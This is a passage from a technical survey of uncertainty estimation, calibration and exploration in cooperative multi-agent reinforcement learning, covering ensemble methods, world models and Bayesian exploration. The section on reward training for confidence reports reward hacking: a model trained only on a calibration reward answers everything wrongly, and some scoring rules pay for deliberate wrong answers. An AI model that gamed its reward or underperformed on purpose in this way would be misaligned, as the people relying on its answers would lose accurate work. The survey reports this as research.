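which is the average of the networks' values plus a multiple of their standard deviation. Suppose "quick" has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and "slow" has 4 and 0.2. With $\beta = 1$ the robot tries quick (5 against 4.2), and with $\beta = 0.3$ it stays with slow (3.6 against 4.06). Each network also learns towards a target that uses the ensemble's average value for the next step, which makes training steadier. After training, each agent takes the action that most of its networks prefer.

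Schäfer and colleagues added EMAX to three standard methods and tested them on 21 tasks with a shared reward. With five networks, EMAX raised the average return by 60% for independent Q-learning, 47% for VDN and 538% for QMIX. The QMIX figure is so large partly because plain QMIX got no reward on several tasks. The EMAX versions did better than the originals on 18, 16 and 20 of the 21 tasks, respectively. Using five networks roughly doubled the computing time, and eight networks did no better than five in the task used to compare them.

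Only part of this gain comes from the uncertainty signal. When Schäfer and colleagues replaced the exploration rule with ordinary random exploration, returns dropped clearly in a foraging task but only slightly in a navigation task with frequent rewards. Replacing the averaged targets hurt every method in both tasks.

The exploration rule also does not need calibrated uncertainty. If every standard deviation were twice as large and $\beta$ half as large, the agents would make the same choices. The rule only needs the standard deviation to be larger where exploring is more useful. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly argues, for single agents, that uncertainty estimates generally contain errors but even biased ones help exploration.

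Schäfer and colleagues argue that disagreement between value networks shows where agents have to coordinate, as well as where data is missing. If a heavy object moves only when both agents grasp it, the reward for grasping depends on what the partner does, so networks that learned from different samples give different values. The networks soon agree on movements that do not depend on the partner. EMAX therefore sends agents towards situations that need teamwork, which is useful, but an engineer cannot take high disagreement as a sign that more trials are needed.

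A small calculation shows how long such disagreement can last. Suppose a partner picks quick half the time, so quick pays 10 or 0 at random. A Q-learner with a fixed learning rate $\alpha$ never settles at exactly 5, because each lift pulls its estimate towards 10 or 0. In the long run the estimate varies around 5 with variance

$$\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha} \times 25$$

which is a standard deviation of about 1.1 at $\alpha = 0.1$. Several such learners with separate samples of lifts would disagree by about that much after ten thousand lifts, and still after a million. For an action that always pays 5, they would agree almost perfectly.

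Disagreement can also be too small. In EMAX, it fades once the agents always succeed or always fail at a task. Two robots that have settled on waiting in the penalty game would agree closely that waiting is worth 2, but their agreement would not show whether they had found the best joint action.

The averaged targets may also hide uncertainty about later steps. Suppose five networks estimate the value of the next situation as 0, 5, 10, 5 and 0. The average is 4, so with a discount factor of 0.9 and no immediate reward, all five learn towards 3.6 for the current step. Given enough data, their values for this step will converge to 3.6, although their estimates for the next one differ widely. If each network used its own target, the values would still range from 0 to 9. Schäfer and colleagues did not test how this affects calibration.

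*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) studied ensembles for single agents that learn from a fixed dataset. It proved that when the members share one deliberately cautious target, the mean minus the standard deviation, the sharing can turn the intended caution into optimism. This happened in 221 of 1,000 simulated cases, and it cannot happen when each member has its own target. The result does not carry over directly to EMAX, which subtracts nothing from its shared target, but it shows that how an ensemble trains can change what its spread means.

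Researchers disagree about how far to trust ensembles, even outside reinforcement learning. *UNIQ* (2026) describes ensembles' epistemic uncertainty as well calibrated because the networks disagree more on data unlike their training data. The scale of the disagreement depends on the task, however, so *UNIQ* rescales it. According to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), ensembles are less calibrated the more their members disagree, so the estimates are least reliable where they matter most. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) found that measured epistemic uncertainty sometimes rose with more training data, although by definition it should fall.

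Agreement can also come from shared mistakes. Before the coding agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study started work, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether the attempt would succeed. They were right in only 13% of those cases.

### When disagreement is mostly noise

Danino and Shimkin tested whether teams make ensembles less reliable. On an 8×8 grid, one taxi carries a passenger to a handoff point, and another takes the passenger to the destination. Handoffs and deliveries earn 10 points. Both taxis must cross a busy road, where they receive a random penalty or bonus, zero on average, whenever they are on it together.

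An ideal epistemic signal would send the taxis to the handoff and destination cells, which they need to learn about. Instead, the disagreement captured by three standard ensemble measures came increasingly from the road, where there is nothing to learn. With more taxis, the road became noisier and the disagreement there grew. Adding a disagreement signal to the taxis' exploration reduced their reward.

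This is probably a general problem for teams. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that if the noise is the same everywhere, differences in a model's predictive spread mostly reflect gaps in its knowledge. If the noise varies between situations, they reflect both noise and gaps in knowledge. In a team, an agent's results depend on its partners in some situations and not in others, so the noise almost always varies.

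Danino and Shimkin's own method, Ensemble-MIX, gives each agent ten critics and uses the kurtosis of their values as the exploration signal:

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j (Q_j - \bar Q)^4}{\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_j (Q_j - \bar Q)^2\Big]^2}$$

The kurtosis of the critics' values is high when a few of them lie far from the rest. In a task where agents hunt prey together, making all the agents act more randomly raised the variance of these values by 44% but their kurtosis by only 4%. The table shows scores from three StarCraft battles and a car-following task, with seven training runs per setting.

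| Task | No exploration signal | Variance as signal | Kurtosis as signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z battle | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| MMM2 battle | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| MMM3 battle | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Car following | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Exploring by variance did worse than using no signal on the three battles, and about the same on car following. Danino and Shimkin did not compare their method with EMAX, whose code was not available to them. They write in an appendix that their ensemble mixes epistemic and aleatoric sources. Kurtosis measures the shape of a spread, not its size, so it cannot serve as an error bar. Three critics with values of 4.9, 5 and 5.1 have the same kurtosis, 1.5, as three with values of 0, 5 and 10.

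Another way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to have each network predict a distribution of returns. In the single-agent method of *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), each network predicts several quantiles, such as a typical bad result and a typical good one. The epistemic part is how much the networks' predictions of each quantile differ, and the aleatoric part is the spread of their average distribution.

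Suppose two networks each predict two quantiles. If both predict 0 and 10, their predictions match, so the epistemic variance is 0, and the spread between the quantiles gives an aleatoric variance of 25. If one predicts 2 for both quantiles and the other predicts 8 for both, the epistemic variance is 9 and the aleatoric variance is 0. The mean value is 5 in both cases. The calculation uses the networks' predictions without checking them, so it can separate the two kinds of uncertainty without making the estimates calibrated.

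### Predicting what a partner will do

The MARL method *CAMMARL* (Gupta, Nath and Kahou, 2023) is designed for calibration in the interval sense, but for partners' actions, not returns. It trains an agent alongside a model that predicts a set of actions its partner might take. The set should contain the partner's real action with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

They build the sets with conformal prediction. A classifier gives each possible action a probability, and the method adds actions to the set, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold. The threshold depends on how well the classifier did on earlier cases. If the classifier gives "lift" 70%, "hold" 20% and "lower" 10%, the set might be "lift or hold". The sets are larger when the classifier is less confident or less accurate.

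The agent with these sets performed nearly as well as one that received its partner's real actions and observations, in both a navigation task and a foraging task. Giving the agent the classifier's raw probabilities did not help as much in navigation. The sets shrank and their coverage rose as training went on.

The formal guarantee of conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble earlier ones, and a partner that is still learning breaks that assumption. The prediction model also needs the partner's observations, so the method does not suit robots that must act on their own sensors alone. Even an agent that can predict its partner's actions exactly may be uncertain about other things that affect the task, such as whether a crate will hold.

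### Whether reward teaches confidence

Language models can state a probability in words, so researchers can directly measure how reward training changes the probabilities they state. Most of these experiments involve one model. If only correct answers are rewarded, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a justified answer, and overconfidence is not penalised.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. They scored the model on similar questions and on six other sets of questions.

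| Training | Similar questions: accuracy | Similar questions: Brier | Other questions: accuracy | Other questions: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the correctness reward evidently assigned near-certainty to almost every answer, so its Brier score improved on similar questions only because it was right more often. It scored 0.37 on similar questions and 0.46 on the others, which is what a model with its accuracy (63.0% and 53.9%) would score if it were always fully confident. Its AUROC was 0.50 on both sets, so its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

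The third row comes from a reward that subtracts the Brier penalty from the reward for a correct answer. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right and it states confidence $c$, the expected reward is

$$p - \big[(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)\big] = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

This is highest when the confidence is accurate and the answer is as likely to be right as possible, so the model gains nothing by trading accuracy for calibration. Damani and colleagues show that other scoring rules need more care. With the logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, earns $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, earns 0, so the model would get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose.

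That failure also occurs in practice when calibration is the only reward. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a smaller model trained only on the Brier score reached an almost perfect score of 0.0001 on questions of medium difficulty, with an accuracy of zero. When the same model was rewarded only for correct answers, its Brier score was 0.37 on those questions and 0.55 on hard ones, where it was right 42.5% of the time. Both scores are close to what it would get by always claiming certainty.

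### Agents that report their confidence to each other

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, tested whether calibration helps a team. Their method, MASCAL, trains language-model agents that work in sequence. In the main set-up, called sequential handoff, one agent searches for the answer to part of a question and passes a report to another, which continues the search and answers the whole question. They may search only three times between them, so the second agent must decide whether to trust the report or use one of their searches to check it.

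Training has four steps:

1. The first agent answers its part, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong, and ends with a marker for high or low confidence. Its stated probability comes from how strongly the model favours one marker over the other.
2. The agent receives a reward for a correct answer and a separate reward, based on the Brier score, for its analysis. A further training signal adjusts the probability itself to match whether the answer was correct.
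3. Fan and colleagues freeze the first agent, and it writes reports for the second agent to train on.
4. The second agent trains in the same way, with extra weight on the parts of its output that change when the first agent's confidence is hidden.

The main comparison is with a team that has the same structure but trains only on correct answers and doesn't pass on confidence. In both teams, the agents train one after the other and each earns a reward for its own answer, whereas agents in the teams from earlier sections learn at the same time from a shared reward. All the agents started from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

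The table gives Brier scores for the final answer, with accuracy in brackets. Report fusion adds another first agent, so the last agent receives two reports on the same sub-question. In answer review, the last agent checks a complete solution. The fourth column is calculated from the reward-only team's accuracy.

| Task | Untrained team | Reward-only team | Reward-only team if it always claimed certainty | MASCAL |
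|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential handoff | 0.41 (41.5%) | 0.45 (47.5%) | 0.53 | 0.19 (59.0%) |
| Report fusion | 0.40 (41.9%) | 0.40 (54.8%) | 0.45 | 0.19 (61.5%) |
| Answer review, logic | 0.30 (60.6%) | 0.23 (73.9%) | 0.26 | 0.15 (76.6%) |
| Answer review, mathematics | 0.36 (60.2%) | 0.26 (72.9%) | 0.27 | 0.08 (78.7%) |

In sequential handoff, reward-only training made the team more accurate but made its confidence estimates worse. The team's confidence score of 0.45 was far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. The team was also less accurate than a single agent trained on the same reward (50.5%). Fan and colleagues suggest that the second agent received a report with no indication of how reliable it was.

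Reward-only training improved the Brier score on the logic and mathematics tasks, which seems to contradict the criticism, but most of that improvement probably comes from accuracy. Accuracy rose by about 13 percentage points on both tasks. For a team that always claimed certainty, that alone would lower the Brier score by about 0.13, but the measured improvements were smaller, 0.07 and 0.10. On mathematics, the reward-only team's final Brier score was barely better than if it had claimed certainty every time, though its AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.81.

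A single agent on the logic questions is a clearer exception. Reward-only training lowered its Brier score from 0.35 to 0.195. An agent that always stated its true accuracy of 71.5% would score 0.204, so this agent's stated confidence was slightly more useful than its average accuracy. Reward training therefore does not always ruin calibration, but the reward does not ensure good calibration.

Errors built up over longer chains. Fan and colleagues gave the same trained agents questions that need three or four linked facts, with one more handoff each time. The reward-only team's Brier score rose to 0.52 with three facts and 0.67 with four, and it answered only 17.2% of the four-fact questions correctly. MASCAL scored 0.19 and 0.17, but it answered only 20.2% of the four-fact questions correctly, and giving 20% confidence on every one would have scored 0.16. Its AUROC was 0.76, however, so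 its confidence still helped to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The second agent used the confidence values it received. When Fan and colleagues hid the first agent's confidence from the trained team in sequential handoff, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 50.0%, and random values lowered it to 49.3%. In the mathematics task, hiding the confidence lowered accuracy by about one point, and random values lowered it by more than five. In report fusion, the team trained without the signal that adjusts the probability had a Brier score of 0.44 and an accuracy of 51.8%. The reward-only team, which passed on no confidence, was more accurate, so passing on bad confidence values can be worse than passing on none.

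Fan and colleagues also compared MASCAL with two methods that train the whole team for a joint result. In sequential handoff, these methods reached accuracies of 48.9% and 49.3%, better than the reward-only team but well below MASCAL. They are the closest in the study to ordinary cooperative MARL, but Fan and colleagues report no Brier scores for them.

Calibrated confidence is also useful after training. If the MASCAL team answers only the 20% of questions it is most confident about, its accuracy is between 86% and 97%, depending on the task. The gains are smaller when confidence is used to choose which answers to recheck with another search. In sequential handoff, rechecking the least confident fifth of answers raised accuracy by 0.74 percentage points, while rechecking a random fifth lowered it by 0.17 because some of the extra searches replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

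## Learning a model of the environment and training inside it

A team that can afford few real trials can use them to learn how its environment behaves, then practise in a simulator built from that knowledge. This is the model-based approach that the first section set against model-free learning. A common version, named Dyna-style after an algorithm that Richard Sutton published in 1990, repeats four steps:

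1. The agents act in the real environment and store each trial: the state, the joint action, the reward and the next state.
2. Neural networks learn from the stored trials to predict the reward and the next state, and often what each agent will observe and whether the episode ends.
3. The agents train inside these networks with any model-free method, such as QMIX or MAPPO.
4. The agents go back to the real environment to collect more trials, and the networks learn from those too.

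Step 2 is ordinary supervised learning, because every stored trial contains the outcome the model should predict. Step 3 reduces the number of real trials needed, because one real trial can serve as the starting point for many imagined ones.

### Why the model needs every agent's action

Suppose robot 1 learns a model of the crate lift from only its own sensors and actions. The non-stationarity that makes independent learning difficult then makes the model inaccurate too. While robot 2 picks its speed at random, the model learns that rising quickly tips the crate half the time. That estimate becomes wrong as soon as robot 2 settles on rising slowly.

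A model that takes both robots' actions as input doesn't have this problem. It learns that the crate tips if one robot lifts quickly and the other slowly, and rises level if both lift quickly. Those facts hold however often each combination occurs, so early trials stay useful.

The model also needs the full state. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a light that comes on ten steps after someone flips the switch, with a countdown that no agent can see. Two moments can look identical to every agent, and the same actions can follow, yet the light comes on in only one case. A model that receives the countdown predicts this correctly, but without it the agents' current observations are not enough, and the model would need at least the last ten steps of everyone's observations and actions.

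The full state is available in a simulator. On real hardware, some of it may be impossible to measure, such as the position of a load that slides inside the crate, and the model then has to work from histories.

### MARCO

In 2022 Zhang and colleagues used these ideas in a method called MARCO. Separate networks predict the reward, the next state, the agents' observations and the end of the episode, mostly from the full state and the joint action. An ensemble predicts the next state, with five networks in two of the test tasks and three in the other. A randomly chosen member generates the imagined trials, so a policy gains little by exploiting one network's mistakes.

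MARCO also trains a second set of policies whose only job is to collect useful data. Their reward is

$$r_{\text{explore}} = \hat{R}(s, \mathbf{a}) + \lambda \sum_k \text{Var}_k(s, \mathbf{a})$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the reward that the model predicts and $\text{Var}_k$ is the variance of the ensemble's predictions for the $k$-th quantity, such as the crate's tilt. With $\lambda = 2$, the value in the experiments, a joint action whose predictions have a total variance of 4 earns a bonus of 8. Where the networks agree, only the task reward counts. Keeping the task reward in the sum stops these explorers from wandering into situations that have nothing to do with the task. They train inside the model, so they use up no real trials until they go out to collect data.

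The previous section described ensembles whose disagreement came mostly from teammates' unpredictable behaviour. This affects MARCO's ensemble less because its model takes teammates' actions as inputs, so they don't act as noise in its data. Randomness in the environment can still cause disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues tested MARCO on three small tasks in which agents have to communicate:

- In the switch riddle, one of three agents, chosen at random, enters a room at each step, and only that agent sees the light switch there. An agent in the room may announce that everyone has been inside. The team earns 1 if that is true and −1 if it is false.
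- In the harder version, all three agents must first cross a bridge three steps long. At every step each agent can also end the episode, for a reward of zero.
- In the reference game, two agents must each reach a landmark of a particular colour, but each knows only the other's colour and can send one of ten messages.

The model-free baseline for each task was the most sample-efficient of independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX, and the same algorithm was then used inside the learned model.

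| Task | Algorithm | Real samples, model-free | Real samples, MARCO | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch riddle | Independent Q-learning | 200,000 | 10,000 | 20 times |
| Reference game | QMIX | 1 million | 50,000 | 20 times |
| Switch riddle with bridge | VDN | 600,000 | 50,000 | 12 times |

Two ablations on the bridge task show how much the results depend on where the data come from. In one, the agents' current policies collected the data, with a random action 10% of the time, and the team failed to solve the task. Random behaviour rarely gets anyone across the bridge. If three agents each choose at random among left, right and ending the episode, the chance at each step that at least one ends it is $1 - (2/3)^3$, or about 0.70. (Zhang and colleagues give 0.3, which is the chance that the episode continues.) Only 2.6% of random episodes survive three steps, the shortest possible crossing,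 so a model trained on such data learns almost nothing about the riddle on the other side.

The other ablation kept the separate explorers but set $\lambda$ to zero, so they pursued only the predicted reward. Without an incentive to go where the model was unsure, the team settled on a suboptimal policy.

The explorers see the full state but the final agents do not, so some of the data may come from situations that the agents could never reach on their own. Even with the savings, 10,000 samples are at least 1,667 episodes, because the riddle lasts at most six steps. That is far more than the ARCO-BO paper's first test problem allows.

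### What the guarantee covers

Zhang and colleagues prove that a simplified model-based method needs a number of trials polynomial in the numbers of states and joint actions. Their algorithm assumes that every combination of state and joint action earns the highest possible reward until the team has tried it $m$ times, which encourages the team to explore untried combinations. When a combination reaches $m$ trials, the algorithm estimates the value of every joint policy inside the model and switches to the best.

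A polynomial bound can still require a very large number of trials. Ten agents with three actions each may have to try all 59,049 joint actions $m$ times in every state. With a discount factor of 0.99, as in the experiments, the bound also includes a factor of ten billion, separate from the number of states. The proof ignores computing time, and evaluating every joint policy is infeasible for all but the smallest problems because the number of policies grows so fast. The result supports the idea that learning can take far fewer real trials than there are joint policies, but it gives no usable estimate of how many trials a task will take.

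### How newer models represent the other agents

Recent methods use **world models**, which compress each observation into a code and predict the next code from the current one and the action. The agents then train on short sequences of predicted codes.

If agents train on the internal codes of a model that has access to all the information, they learn to rely on information they will lack when they act alone. Three recent methods address this problem in different ways.

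Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou (2025), in *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the difficulty by giving the model only one agent's view at a time. Their method, MATWM, adds a teammate predictor that guesses the other agents' next actions from that agent's own history. The agent's policy uses these guesses both in imagination and in the real environment. Memory needs stay modest as the team grows. Because the model goes out of date as teammates learn, they train it mostly on recent trials. Performance still dipped occasionally, and they suspect that the model was out of date relative to the policies.

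In *GAWM*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead fuse all the agents' observations inside the model. The model then reconstructs what each agent would see, and each agent's policy trains only on that agent's reconstructed observation, so it does not have to adapt at execution. When they removed the fusion step, the model's prediction error rose on all four maps they checked. It increased by a third on one map and almost doubled on another.

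*MA-JEPA* (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) combines a joint predictor with a local model for each agent. The joint predictor takes every agent's state and action and predicts a code for each agent's next observation. Each agent's local model then processes that code exactly as it would process a real observation. Only the local models run after training. The joint predictor never reconstructs the observation, so it need not use capacity on details that matter only for reconstruction.

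The teammate predictor was essential to MATWM on some tasks. Without it, the win rate fell from 65% to zero in a battle between two groups of eight marines, and from 74% to zero in another crowded battle. In a cooperative version of Pong it made no useful difference (54.5 with it and 56.3 without). Deihim and colleagues suggest that tracking the ball matters more there than anticipating the partner.

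### Results at equal trial budgets

All three methods have results on StarCraft battles from SMAC. Kaplowitz and colleagues give each algorithm the same number of real steps. The table shows average win rates over up to three training runs. DMAWM is another world model from 2026.

| Battle | Real steps | MA-JEPA | DMAWM | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 100,000 | 97.3 | 95.7 | 100.0 | 13.7 |
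| 2s3z | 100,000 | 78.7 | 88.0 | 8.0 | 31.3 |
| 8m | 100,000 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 65.7 | 83.0 |
| MMM | 100,000 | 91.0 | 90.0 | 20.7 | 3.0 |
| so_many_baneling | 100,000 | 95.0 | 99.5 | 77.0 | 21.7 |
| 3s_vs_4z | 100,000 | 74.0 | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 200,000 | 78.3 | 75.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| corridor | 400,000 | 66.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the last three battles, the world models were winning most of their test games before the model-free methods had won any. Averaged over all eight battles, MA-JEPA won 84% of games, DMAWM 86%, MAPPO 34% and QMIX 19%. This is strong evidence that learning a model reduces the number of trials agents need.

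MAPPO wins on 2s_vs_1sc, a battle of two units against one. Across the three papers, the advantage of using a model fades there as the budget grows. This comparison is rough because the papers' set-ups differ and the middle row gives medians.

| Real steps on 2s_vs_1sc | World model | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 93 (GAWM) | 0 |
| 50,000 | 96 (MATWM) | 18 |
| 100,000 | 97 (MA-JEPA) | 100 |

Shi and colleagues describe this as a general pattern, in which earlier model-based methods fall behind model-free ones in final performance and stability when samples are not limited. In the much longer runs by Yu and colleagues, MAPPO reached near-perfect win rates on most battles, which leaves little room for a model-based method to do better.

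Learning a model doesn't always help, even when trials are scarce. Deihim and colleagues tested seven methods on 12 battles, with 50,000 steps for the easier ones and 200,000 for the harder. MATWM had an average win rate of 61%, ahead of two other world models, MARIE (57%) and MAMBA (45%). But MBVD, an older world model, averaged 17%, the same as MAPPO and below QMIX (21%) and QPLEX (24%).

They also tested MATWM on games where agents observe images. In Pistonball, where 20 agents move a ball by raising and lowering pistons, MATWM scored 92.6 after 50,000 steps, while the best of four model-free methods scored 8.4. Earlier studies suggest that the model-free methods would need around a million steps to catch up.

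The three papers do not compare their methods with one another. The MATWM and GAWM papers each report their own method as the best on average, against baselines that the same researchers ran. The gap between world models and model-free methods at small sample budgets is too large and too consistent for bias in those comparisons to explain it. The ranking of the world models is much less certain.

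### Policies that exploit the model's mistakes

Training a policy inside a learned model favours actions with high predicted reward, including those whose predicted reward is high only because the model is wrong. Larger teams make this worse because they have more joint actions whose reward the model can overestimate. Suppose every joint action in a task has a true reward of 5, and the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. For two robots with three actions each, the highest predicted reward among the nine joint actions will be about 8 on average. For ten robots, the highest among the 59,049 will be between 13 and 14, although the true reward is still 5.

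Errors also build up over the steps of an imagined sequence. If each step has a 5% chance of going seriously wrong, 23% of sequences have gone wrong after five steps and 56% after sixteen. According to Deihim and colleagues, each additional agent is another source of such errors, so sequences long enough to be useful for one agent are often too long for a team.

Short imagined sequences limit the damage from model errors, but they leave out consequences that take longer to appear. MA-JEPA, which imagines five steps ahead, did worst relative to DMAWM on 3s_vs_4z, where a unit has to approach, hit and retreat repeatedly. Kaplowitz and colleagues suspect that this pattern takes more than five steps, but they have not yet tested that explanation.

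The ensemble's disagreement offers another defence. MARCO adds it to the explorers' reward, since a real trial will soon correct the model. If no more real trials are possible, it is more sensible to subtract the disagreement, so that the agents stay where the model is probably right.

### Learning from a fixed set of trials

In **offline** learning, the agents learn from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything themselves. This suits an engineer with old records of expensive experiments, but it is especially awkward for teams of agents.

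Suppose that in the records of past crate lifts, both robots were quick half the time and both slow the other half, with an average reward of 8. If each robot independently copies its own recorded habits, it picks quick half the time. The robots then differ in half of their lifts, which never happened in the records, and earn only 4 on average.

Barde's thesis *Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) calls this the offline coordination problem and divides it in two. The agents have to agree on one of the strategies in the data (strategy agreement) and adjust to each other's exact behaviour (strategy fine-tuning). Barde found that the leading offline methods of the time failed at offline coordination, and that even fully centralised methods failed at fine-tuning. The thesis proposes MOMA-PPO, which trains the agents together inside an ensemble of world models so that they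 discover mismatches that don't appear in the data. To keep the agents from exploiting the models, MOMA-PPO adapts the imagined sequences to the ensemble's uncertainty and keeps predictions within the range of values in the dataset. Barde reports that it solves both parts of the problem.

A 2026 study measured more closely what an uncertainty penalty does. Nguyen and Wellman (2026), in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, worked on a bargaining game, so their agents do not share a reward. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pool of items, each player values the items differently and privately, and both get nothing if they fail to agree in time. Each player trains in an ensemble of models to maximise

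$$\sum_t \big[\bar{R}_i(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\,\rho(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

where $\bar{R}_i$ is the ensemble's average prediction of player $i$'s reward, and $\rho$ is the largest gap between any two members' reward predictions, added up over the players. With $\lambda = 4$, an action with a predicted reward of 10 and a gap of 2 is worth 2. One with a predicted reward of 6 and a gap of 0.5 is worth 4, so the player prefers it.

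An equilibrium needs more than that, because confirming it requires knowing what happens when a player departs from it. In some training episodes, the player therefore learns to steer towards situations in which the ensemble's predictions agree whatever the opponent does. The share of these episodes falls to zero during training.

Nguyen and Wellman score each solution by its regret in the real game, meaning how much a player could still gain by switching strategy. Regret is zero at an equilibrium. The datasets contained 500 to 2,000 games, played at random or by strategies close to equilibrium. All three methods in the table use the same cautious rule for choosing which opponents to train against, so the methods in the first two columns differ only in the penalties.

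| Dataset | With uncertainty penalties | Without | Without, mixed with a copy of the recorded play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random games | 4.23 | 5.01 | 4.00 |
| 1,000 random games | 2.40 | 3.20 | 2.62 |
| 2,000 random games | 1.66 | 2.24 | 2.15 |
| 500 near-equilibrium games | 2.02 | 2.71 | 2.91 |
| 1,000 near-equilibrium games | 1.10 | 1.42 | 2.00 |
| 2,000 near-equilibrium games | 0.88 | 1.03 | 1.85 |

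The penalties lowered regret on every dataset, although the difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. Copying the recorded play helped on random games and, with only 500 games, did slightly better than the penalties, probably because the ensemble cannot reliably tell safe situations from unsafe ones with so little data. Copying raised regret on the near-equilibrium games because, as with the crate, the records mix several equilibria, and a mixture of equilibria need not be an equilibrium.

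Trained solutions with more disagreement also had less accurate payoff estimates. But a heavier penalty did not always reduce regret. With 1,000 random games and other settings fixed, regret was 2.26 at $\lambda = 2$, 2.12 at $\lambda = 4$ and 3.75 at $\lambda = 6$. The most cautious players estimated payoffs accurately but chose low-value strategies.

The penalty therefore depends on choosing $\lambda$ well. Nguyen and Wellman chose theirs by comparing regret in the real game, which an engineer with only previously recorded data cannot do. Disagreement does not correspond to a stated probability, so $\lambda$ has to be tuned by trial and error to set its scale. The next section covers methods that plan with confidence bounds instead.

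### The cost in computing

A learned model replaces real trials with computation. MATWM updates both the world model and the agents after every real step, so a run of 50,000 steps includes almost as many rounds of training. GAWM's fusion step makes each round slightly slower. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that model-based methods usually take longer to train, and assume that computation is easier to obtain than real interaction.

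Their figures allow a rough check of that assumption. Every MARCO experiment finished in under 12 hours on one graphics processor. In the worst case, MARCO took the full 12 hours and the model-free method needed no computing time. MARCO, which saved 190,000 real samples in the switch riddle, would then save time overall if each sample took longer than about 0.23 seconds to collect. In the reference game, where it saved 950,000, the threshold is about 0.05 seconds, roughly one control step of a physical robot. Fast simulators produce samples thousands of times more quickly, so a model saves no time there.

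Slow engineering simulators are the opposite case. In the wing study, each control step took nearly seven minutes to simulate, so a learned model would almost immediately save more computing time than it used. Even then, 10,000 steps, the fewest used in MARCO's experiments, would take 46 days to simulate one after another. MARCO, MATWM, GAWM and MA-JEPA all ran on games and small simulated tasks, so their results don't show whether a learned model of something like airflow would be accurate enough to train in.

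## Bayesian exploration in multi-agent learning

The uncertainty bonuses and penalties in the previous section all need a tuned weight, because an ensemble's disagreement is not a probability. Bayesian methods use explicit probabilities. The learner starts with a probability for each way the environment might work (the prior) and updates it after every trial using Bayes' rule to get the posterior. It can then calculate a trial's value, counting both the reward and the better decisions that the result may allow later.

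In a team, each agent also needs beliefs about its partners. Even if robot 1 knew exactly how the crate behaves, it would still have to predict what robot 2 will do. *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2003) describes a learner with beliefs about both the environment and its partners. Each agent sees the state and everyone's actions and rewards, but initially does not know which states or rewards any joint action leads to.

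### Beliefs as counts

For each state and joint action, the learner keeps one number $n_j$ for every possible outcome $j$. Together these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a probability to every possible set of outcome probabilities. The learner's best estimate for outcome $j$ is

$$\Pr(j) = \frac{n_j}{\sum_k n_k}$$

and when outcome $j$ occurs, the learner adds 1 to $n_j$.

Suppose both robots rise quickly, and the crate either stays level or tips. If each outcome starts with a count of 1, the estimated chance of a level lift is 50%. After three level lifts, the counts are 4 and 1, and the estimate is 80%.

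Larger counts mean the learner has less left to find out. After 50 level lifts and 50 tips, both counts are 51, so the estimate is 50%, the same as at the start. But one more level lift would now raise it only to 50.5%, whereas a level lift at the start would have raised it to 67%.

Beliefs about a partner work the same way. Suppose a robot can go left, wait or go right, and its partner sees it go left once. If the partner started with a count of 1 for each action, it now expects left with probability 50%. If it started with 0.1 for each, it expects left with probability 85%. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier used starting counts of 0.1 or 1, so the prior strongly affected early predictions.

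Such counts model the partner as having fixed habits. The paper's general theory also covers partners whose behaviour depends on what has happened so far, so a learner could predict how its actions will change its partner's behaviour. The experiments used only the simple counts, which leave out this influence.

### What a trial is worth

The learner's **belief state** $b$ contains its beliefs about the environment and its partners, the current state and any history it needs to predict the partners. The value of agent $i$'s action $a_i$ is

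$$Q(a_i, b) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Pr(a_{-i} \mid b) \sum_{s',\, r} \Pr(s', r \mid a_i, a_{-i}, b)\,\big[r + \gamma V(b')\big]$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the partners' actions, $b'$ is the belief state after the trial, and $V(b')$ is the value of the best action from there. A trial whose result could change later decisions raises the average of $V(b')$. This increase is the **value of information**. It makes a separate rule for exploring unnecessary.

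Nobody can compute these values exactly for realistic problems, because there are far too many possible belief states. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier used two approximations.

The first, one-step lookahead, considers every result an action could have, updates the beliefs for each, and assumes the learner will learn nothing after that. If the best action under the updated beliefs earns 5 per play, the discounted future reward is $5/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 at $\gamma = 0.95$.

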